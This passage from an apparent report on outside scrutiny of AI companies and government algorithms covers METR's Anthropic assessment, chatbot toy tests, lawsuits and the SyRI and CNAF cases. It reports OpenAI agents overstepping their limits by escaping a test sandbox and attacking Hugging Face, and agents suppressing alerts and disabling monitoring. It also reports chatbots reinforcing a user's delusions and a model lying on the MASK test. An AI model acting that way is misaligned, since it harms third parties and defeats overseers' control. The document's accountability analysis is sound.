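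Access to unreleased models affected the estimate, which rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the newest internal models were added, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Still, the public evidence supports the claim that progress has sped up more strongly than the claim that it has doubled, since a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any change.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may not lead anywhere.

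METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

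METR's access allowed it to catch a misleading public statement. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader would take the public one to mean that Anthropic was well short of doubling its speed.

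In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed.

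METR published its assessment and review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company might have reached the same decision without METR's work.

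### Tests of toys and chatbots

Consumer and child-safety groups mostly test products that are already on sale, so they don't need to negotiate with the makers. In late 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys with built-in chatbots, though one could not stay online long enough for a full test. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and sex, and examined privacy and parental controls. The toys usually avoided unsuitable subjects in short exchanges, but their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour.

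The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model by default. It told the researchers where to find knives and pills, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, began a safety review and thanked the researchers for pointing out the risks. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. These responses came within days and concerned the product PIRG had tested, so there is little doubt that the tests prompted them. But FoloToy resumed sales about a week later.

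A retailer can do more, because its rules apply to every maker that wants to sell through it. AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety* reported that by early December 2026 Amazon required approval to sell AI toys on its site and was removing most unapproved chatbot toys aimed at children. PIRG, whose tests had found toys discussing sex, drugs and dangerous acts, said the removal was far along. These findings gave Amazon a good reason to act, but the timing doesn't prove that Amazon acted because of them, since it could also have been worried about lawsuits or new laws.

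Some groups count harmful responses. In 2025 researchers from ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, used accounts registered to children to talk to 50 characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. In 50 hours they recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. This is strong evidence that the safeguards on children's accounts were poor, but an ordinary child might see harmful content less often, because the researchers chose the characters and looked for problems.

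PIRG's sample is similarly limited, since a handful of toys can't represent the whole market. Makers can also change the model behind a toy without changing the toy itself, so a result may soon be out of date. Still, a single conversation about lighting matches may be enough for a parent to decide against buying a toy.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Incident databases collect reports of things that have already gone wrong. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which takes reports of alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD runs a similar monitor that finds news stories automatically.

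Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous. But a rate compares the number of harms with the amount of use:

rate = harmful incidents ÷ times people used AI

If use doubled over the same period, reported incidents per use fell by 22 percent (1.56 ÷ 2 = 0.78). Nobody has a good count of how often people use AI, and the number of harmful incidents is uncertain too. Journalists may report more cases because AI has become a bigger story, while victims of a discreet fraud may tell nobody. The totals also depend on what counts as one incident, since the attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one or as 700.

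Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, with many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Incidents inside companies are even harder to count. According to The Decoder, a METR report from earlier in 2026 documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. The databases are most useful for learning what kinds of failure can happen and for finding cases to investigate.

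### When the company controls access

Testers can buy a toy without permission, but they need a developer's consent to see its internal records. The developer can decide whom to admit, what to show them and how much they may publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. McCandlish similarly defended the redactions in METR's November assessment, arguing that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

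This argument deserves some weight even from people who distrust Anthropic. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make things worse. But a company could use the same argument to withhold almost any good evidence of how fast its research is moving, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report were justified on balance. In November 2026, it reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and complained that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

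The terms of access improved during 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it required no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's findings. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's findings depend on it.

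Evaluators need companies to invite them back, whatever their contracts say. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined. Access can also end too early. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

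The usual proposal for protecting people who test public products is a legal safe harbour. In 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing products in good faith. This would help outsiders who want to probe a chatbot in ways its terms of use forbid, but it wouldn't give them access to internal records.

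METR wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. If companies agreed to this before an incident, they would find it harder to limit an inquiry to a single week that suited them, though a voluntary agreement would still depend on their willingness to keep it.

Mandatory audits would prevent AI developers from refusing outside scrutiny. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How well such audits work would still depend on the details. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If an auditor can see everything but publish little, the public, like METR's readers now, has to trust findings without seeing much of the evidence.

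Governments could also demand the evidence themselves. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that lawmakers ask for METR's full report. If they kept the report confidential, they could check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

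## Open letters, complaints and lawsuits aimed at AI companies

Members of Congress can force an AI company to open its records. A state attorney general can also do so by serving a subpoena, and a judge can order either side in a lawsuit to produce documents. Civil society organisations cannot do this themselves, so they try to persuade an official who can, or they represent someone with the right to sue.

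### From a letter to a court order

Most demands for information begin with a letter, which a company is free to ignore. The company is more likely to answer if the signatories can make trouble for it, for instance by going to the press. A complaint to a regulator is more forceful because it gives evidence of a broken law to someone who can investigate. The regulator may still do nothing, and may not even tell the group that complained that it has taken no action.

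A regulator that investigates can serve a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Companies often object, redact or hand over as little as they can, and the regulator must then ask a court to enforce it. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A judge rules on objections and can punish a party that withholds evidence. The public still may not see the documents, because courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential.

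In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general accused the company of failing to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena at the end of that month, which his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

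Bonta sued on 16 November. In the complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the subpoenas revealed little that was not already public. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI did admit to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

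### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners are much more likely to succeed when a company needs an official's consent, as OpenAI did in 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled and that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider the public interest as well as its shareholders. Under that plan, the non-profit would have lost control of the subsidiary.

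OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, could object. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, so its directors can't simply give investors control of a valuable business. Campaigners therefore had to convince two officials, which is easier than convincing a legislature.

They made their case in several letters. A coalition of non-profit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent Bonta a 29-page petition asking him to investigate. According to Techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*, the coalition accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from what it had promised as a public good. Researchers, academics and former OpenAI employees signed a second letter, "Not for Private Gain",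 in April 2025. According to Lawfare, they urged both attorneys general to demand an explanation of how the plan served the non-profit's original mission and to make sure the non-profit kept control.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) gave Bonta much the same explanation in a letter.

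Companies rarely credit outsiders with changing their plans, so these statements are valuable evidence of influence, but they are also self-serving. OpenAI was writing to an official who could still block the restructuring, so it had good reason to flatter him and look responsive. It is also unclear whom it meant by "civic leaders". In the same letter, OpenAI described a commission it had set up to advise it and to learn from civic leaders "who share its vision". It may have been crediting people it chose to consult rather than the coalitions that opposed it.

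Other explanations are possible. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told a court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, so the April letter cannot have started her review. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop the conversion, though OpenAI was unlikely to give him credit, since its letter to Bonta accused him of harassment and misinformation. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because only they could withhold consent. The coalitions gave them legal arguments and showed that many people would object if they approved the original plan, but nobody outside the attorneys general's offices can say how much difference this made.

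The campaigners won less than the announcement suggested. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the revised plan kept every other main step, including removing the cap on investors' returns. Any profit above the cap would have gone to the non-profit, so removing it could cost the charity a great deal of money if OpenAI became as valuable as its leaders hoped. The coalition behind the petition had also wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to a non-profit independent of the company, but this did not happen.

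Investors seem to have lost little. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, and Altman said investors were still happy to fund the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. PYMNTS also reported that the non-profit would become the new corporation's largest shareholder, but when the restructuring closed in October 2025, the non-profit received a stake of about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27.

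In June 2025 two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online archive of concerns about the company's restructuring, leadership and safety practices. It came out a month after OpenAI's reversal, while the attorneys general were still negotiating the final terms. The archive drew mainly on press reports, court filings and statements by former employees, so most of the evidence was already public, but it gave officials and lawyers a convenient record of the case against OpenAI.

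The attorneys general used their leverage to address safety as well as control. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The attorneys general raised child safety with the company the following month, and Taylor said that it was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns, according to SHOOTonline. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agreement that cleared the restructuring was binding and included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The coalitions could not have obtained an enforceable promise by themselves, but the committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face nine months later.

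### Whether OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project soon invoked SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level as removing existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain the model could do this but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 80 percent of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

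A High rating brings several duties. The framework has a table with one column for the risks and another for the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity risk, the safeguards column requires:

- security controls to protect the model itself;
- safeguards against misuse before the model goes to outside users;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment".

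The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its own rules required, and had therefore also broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

OpenAI's defence depends on the phrase "long-range autonomy" in its framework. The phrase refers to a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous.

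The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the framework's column on risks, where OpenAI reasons that a model good at both hacking and working alone could escape its test environment or switch off its monitoring. The safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

A second table in the framework, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any of the main risk categories. This gives OpenAI some support, because it links the safeguards to autonomy. But if the safeguards were required only for autonomous models, this rule would already cover those with High cyber risk, and OpenAI would have had little need to list misalignment safeguards separately under cybersecurity. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous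 capability" as an argument OpenAI can make when assessing whether its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a safeguards report, rather than used it as a reason not to write one. The critics' reading fits the published text better, though OpenAI may sincerely have meant something else.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the system card, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. This evidence makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify, though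 it doesn't prove that the model could have carried out a serious attack unaided.

OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the framework required the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI probably broke it. The Midas Project established this from the framework and the system card, without special access.

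The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing SB 53 but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether it was working on the claim. The law gave the Midas Project no right to sue. In the watchdog's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher complains that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. She also argues that the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. OpenAI was probably more worried about the bad publicity than the fine.

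The dispute returned in July, when the models that attacked Hugging Face worked without human direction for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI plainly had a model with long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). This is a fair question about the newer models, but their behaviour can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

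Johnston and others also argued that the newer models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording was again open to dispute, because one route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and announced that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The attack is a far better explanation for these steps than the February complaint. OpenAI had promised clearer wording in the system card before the Midas Project complained.

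Complaints of this kind are easiest to prove when a company has promised something measurable. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. Even under SB 53, a company has some choice over which promises are legally binding. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to comply with SB 53 and left its main policy voluntary.

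### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older and broader laws. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by promising strict controls on its experiments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger a whole community, such as pollution. On this theory, OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

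California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It is also seeking civil penalties. The first defendant named in the complaint is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that campaigners had fought to keep in charge.

These laws let the state act even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The reporting rule excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project made a similar argument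 in February, but the complaint also uses the alleged failures as evidence that OpenAI misled people.

Most of the evidence in the complaint's introduction comes from OpenAI, including the company's admission about losing control of its agents. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The introduction credits unnamed "third parties" with helping to identify similar attacks. It describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents, which is consistent with the roughly 700 that the researchers from METR and Redwood Research counted, but doesn't credit those researchers.

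OpenAI has used outside findings in its own defence. Its spokesperson told Boone that the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack proved its openness. Non-profit investigations of a company can therefore help it in court as well as hurt it. The spokesperson also objected that California was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

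To win its public nuisance claim, the state must show more than a single attack that is now over. The complaint therefore alleges other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign governments' health databases, and argues that the company's testing is a continuing danger. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Suits over harm from chatbots

Private lawsuits over chatbots start with one person's injury, which gives the victim or their family the right to sue. Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project), a non-profit litigation and advocacy group, has brought many of them with other law firms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones in California's courts. The state's courts have combined many of these cases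 into a coordinated proceeding, which should spare the families' lawyers from fighting separately over the same internal documents.

One complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in 2025. During a manic episode, he came to believe he was Jesus Christ. When he told ChatGPT he was worried he might be delusional, it called his experience a possible "divine calling" and described doubt as part of the journey. The complaint also quotes encouraging messages the chatbot sent on the day of the attempt.

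Lines is suing OpenAI on several grounds, including strict product liability and negligence. He can win the product liability claims by proving that ChatGPT had a defective design or inadequate warnings and that this harmed him, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. For negligence, he must show that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. He wants damages and a court order requiring better safeguards for other users.

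The lawsuits have made public long passages from private conversations with chatbots. Researchers who test a chatbot can show that it sometimes gives dangerous replies, but they have to invent the user. Lines's messages show how GPT-4o behaved over weeks with a seriously ill man. His lawyers could publish them without OpenAI's cooperation because he had his own chat history.

However, the lawyers chose the passages, and the full record might include replies that urged him to get help. His illness also makes it hard to establish what caused the attempt. He might have become delusional without ChatGPT, although its replies could still have made the episode worse or longer. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o's responses were sometimes "overly supportive but disingenuous", which helps show that the model had a fault but doesn't establish that it caused this injury.

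The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week to release GPT-4o sooner. Discovery is very important in these cases because chat records can't prove such claims. Lines's lawyers would need OpenAI's internal messages and test results, or sworn testimony from people who were there.

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT after the suit over the 16-year-old's death, before any verdict. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions since the suit and by a talk with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit probably contributed to these changes, but OpenAI also had another strong reason to please Bonta, because it still needed his consent to restructure.

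State governments have since brought similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general was requesting information on a wide range of topics by June 2026. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, the day Tech Justice Law filed its four new cases. They accuse it of making false safety claims while its chatbot encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. Iowa added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents.

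The private suits had already put many of these harms on the public record, which may have made the states' work easier. But Bernard and Hendrix see a close resemblance between the states' suits and their earlier claims against Meta, which ended in a large settlement in August. The attorneys general may simply have been repeating a strategy that worked. The eight suits also provide less independent evidence than eight unrelated suits would, because the states share the same lawyers and large parts of the text are identical.

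### How much legal documents prove

A complaint is one side's account of what happened. Lawyers are not allowed to knowingly make things up, but they can allege facts that they believe and hope to prove later. California, for example, makes its allegations against OpenAI "on information and belief". The documents quoted in a complaint can be much stronger evidence. An authentic chat record proves what a chatbot wrote, and a company cannot easily take back its own admission.

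When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Tech Justice Law also represented Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of that case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This was an important legal victory for families, but the judge made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

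That question never went to trial, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle. A settlement is poor evidence of guilt, since a company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, but it can still change the company's conduct. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups over its facial recognition database. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to stop selling access to most private companies across the United States, and to stop selling it to Illinois police for five years.

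A judgment after a trial offers the best evidence, because both sides could challenge the documents and question the witnesses. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A verdict for Lines would establish that OpenAI was legally responsible for what happened to him, but not how often ChatGPT harms other people.

Non-profit lawyers who want a company's records made public may also face a conflict with their clients. A trial could bring out internal documents that no scorecard or product test would reveal, but it could take years and would require a grieving family to relive their loss. If the company offers a good settlement on condition that the evidence stays secret, the family decides whether to accept it, and their lawyers have to respect that decision.

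## Scrutiny of governments' use of AI

Governments use software to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud and which defendants to hold before trial, and to identify faces in a crowd. Some of these systems are modern AI and others are fairly simple statistical formulas. The people affected often don't know the software exists, and they can't switch to another benefits office or police force.

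Outsiders have legal tools against public bodies that they lack against companies. Records laws in many countries let people request documents from a public body without first showing that it harmed them. Public bodies must also respect constitutional and human rights such as privacy and equal treatment. These tools are weaker when the police or security services are involved, because records laws usually exempt material that could help criminals or endanger the country. They are also weaker when a government buys its software from a company that treats the details as trade secrets.

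### How outsiders find out what a public body uses

Most inquiries start with a records request. The public body can release the documents, black out parts of them or refuse, and the group can then appeal, which may take years. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study, concludes that France's right to information about public algorithms does not work in practice. Individuals can also ask for their own files. Three French groups run a website, Espace de droits, with tools for requesting personal data and explanations from welfare agencies.

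Outsiders can use a public register of algorithms to work out what information to request. Canada requires federal departments to assess automated systems that help decide people's cases and to publish information about them. The Netherlands has a central register, and Colombia requires state bodies to disclose each system's purpose, data and developer. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 percent of the 135 countries it studied require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems. Even a good register has limits, because agencies write their own entries and a description of a system's purpose doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes.

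Insiders can describe informal practices that no register would list. A former inspector at France's family benefits offices told the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) that inspectors commonly phone contacts in the police to ask what their files contain about a claimant, and do the formal paperwork afterwards.

Outsiders can also study a system's results without seeing its code. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, did this in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial program that Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. The reporters:

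1. used Florida's records law to get the scores of more than 18,000 people from 2013 and 2014;
2. matched names and birth dates with public criminal records;
3. checked which of about 7,200 defendants faced new charges within two years;
4. compared the program's mistakes for Black and white defendants.

The main measure was the false positive rate:

false positive rate = people scored as higher risk who did not reoffend ÷ all people who did not reoffend

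ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the COMPAS risk score found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among people rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants did reoffend. Both sets of calculations were correct. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both measures at once. Outcome data can therefore provide strong evidence of a disparity without settling whether it is unfair. The records are also flawed because they count arrests and charges, which depend partly on where the police look for crime.

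### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Dutch campaigners won a landmark case on government use of algorithms without seeing the code or any outcome data. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let municipalities and national agencies combine their records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

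Article 8 allows a state to intrude on privacy for a good reason if the intrusion is proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason and that the state could use new technology to do it. But it held that a government adopting such technology has a special responsibility to strike a fair balance, and that the SyRI legislation failed to strike one.

Much of the court's reasoning concerned secrecy. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself, but gave the judges no way to check this. It did not tell people that the system had processed their data unless they asked, so they could hardly object. The legislation also covered 17 broad categories of data, including taxes, debts, housing and education, and required no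 independent review of whether a particular project needed them all.

The state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The judges did not find that it discriminated against anyone, but they said the risk was real and that nobody could rule it out without knowing how the model worked. The case matters so much to later campaigners because secrecy counted against the state. Plaintiffs normally have to prove their claims, which is nearly impossible when the other side holds all the evidence. A scorecard can give an AI company a bad grade for hiding how its model works, but no court can rule against a private company merely because it is secretive.

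The state did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the court had struck down only one piece of legislation and left room for a better one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and some private ones pool and analyse data to fight fraud and organised crime.

### The French family-benefits score

French groups have taken a similar argument to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, gives claimants a risk score between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose whom to check. Amnesty International (2024), which published the groups' complaint in English, put the number of people affected at 32.3 million.

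La Quadrature du Net began with records requests. The agency would not release the version then in use, but the group obtained the code of older ones and published an analysis in November 2023. According to Couturier, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question to the government from a member of parliament, the factors in the model carried weights from −0.81 to +0.89. CNAF used logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which each weight changes the odds of the predicted outcome, here a serious error in someone's payments:

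new odds = old odds × e^weight

A yes-or-no factor with a weight of +0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so an estimated risk of 10 percent for a claimant would rise to 21 percent. Factors that raise a score include having a low income, being unemployed and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

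To get a decision they could challenge, the groups then asked CNAF's director to stop the scoring. The director did not reply, and French law treated this as a refusal, dated 16 September 2024. A month later, 15 organisations sued. ANAS's *15 organisations de la société civile attaquent l'algorithme de notation* (2024), a press release from the national association of social workers, called the lawsuit the first in France against a targeting algorithm run by a body with a public service mission.

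The plaintiffs' evidence improved as the case went on. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsperson, sent the court an opinion that, by the plaintiffs' account, confirmed serious discrimination. In December the plaintiffs submitted an internal CNAF study of the model's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out in a later filing that the study covers both the model in use until January 2026 and its replacement. CNAF therefore can't easily dismiss it as criticism of a problem it has already fixed. The study is also better evidence than the 2023 analysis because CNAF has the claimants' real data, whereas outsiders with only the code can't tell how many people from each group the system selects.

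The plaintiffs argue that the scoring uses far too much personal data for the purpose of recovering overpayments. They also argue that it discriminates directly, by treating certain claimants as suspicious because of who they are, and indirectly, through neutral-looking factors that mainly affect a protected group. For example, most single parents are women, so a model that penalises single parents mostly penalises women.

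The plaintiffs also rely on Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A human inspector carries out the check, so the question is whether choosing someone for a check is itself such a decision. The EU's top court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling helps the plaintiffs, although an intrusive inspection isn't quite the same as a refused loan.

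CNAF defends the system as a way to combine effective checks with transparency and ethics. It set up an ethics committee in 2025 and took steps to reduce bias in the new model, whose source code it released on 15 January 2026. But the committee had reservations, and CNAF's (2025) note of its discussions recorded that the Council of Europe had been calling since 2017 for an end to targeting models, which would mean choosing people at random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

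Random checks would treat everyone alike, but inspectors would need to check more people to find the same number of errors. If 10 percent of all files contained a serious error, compared with 30 percent of the highest-scoring ones, finding 30 errors would take about 300 random checks instead of 100 checks of the highest-scoring files. About 270 of the people checked, rather than 70, would have no serious error in their files. Some legislators think the extra checks are worthwhile. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, which cites the lawsuit, would make checks random unless officials had specific signs of fraud.

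By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, bringing the total to 25. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's top court, whose answer would matter across Europe. They expected a hearing that spring, and the case was still undecided when they filed further observations in February. The court has shown it will order changes to public software. *Public services* (Conseil d'État, 2026) summarises a May ruling, won by several associations, that gave the state six months to let foreigners correct errors in their online residence applications. However, that platform isn't AI, and letting users correct a form is a much smaller change than abolishing a fraud score.

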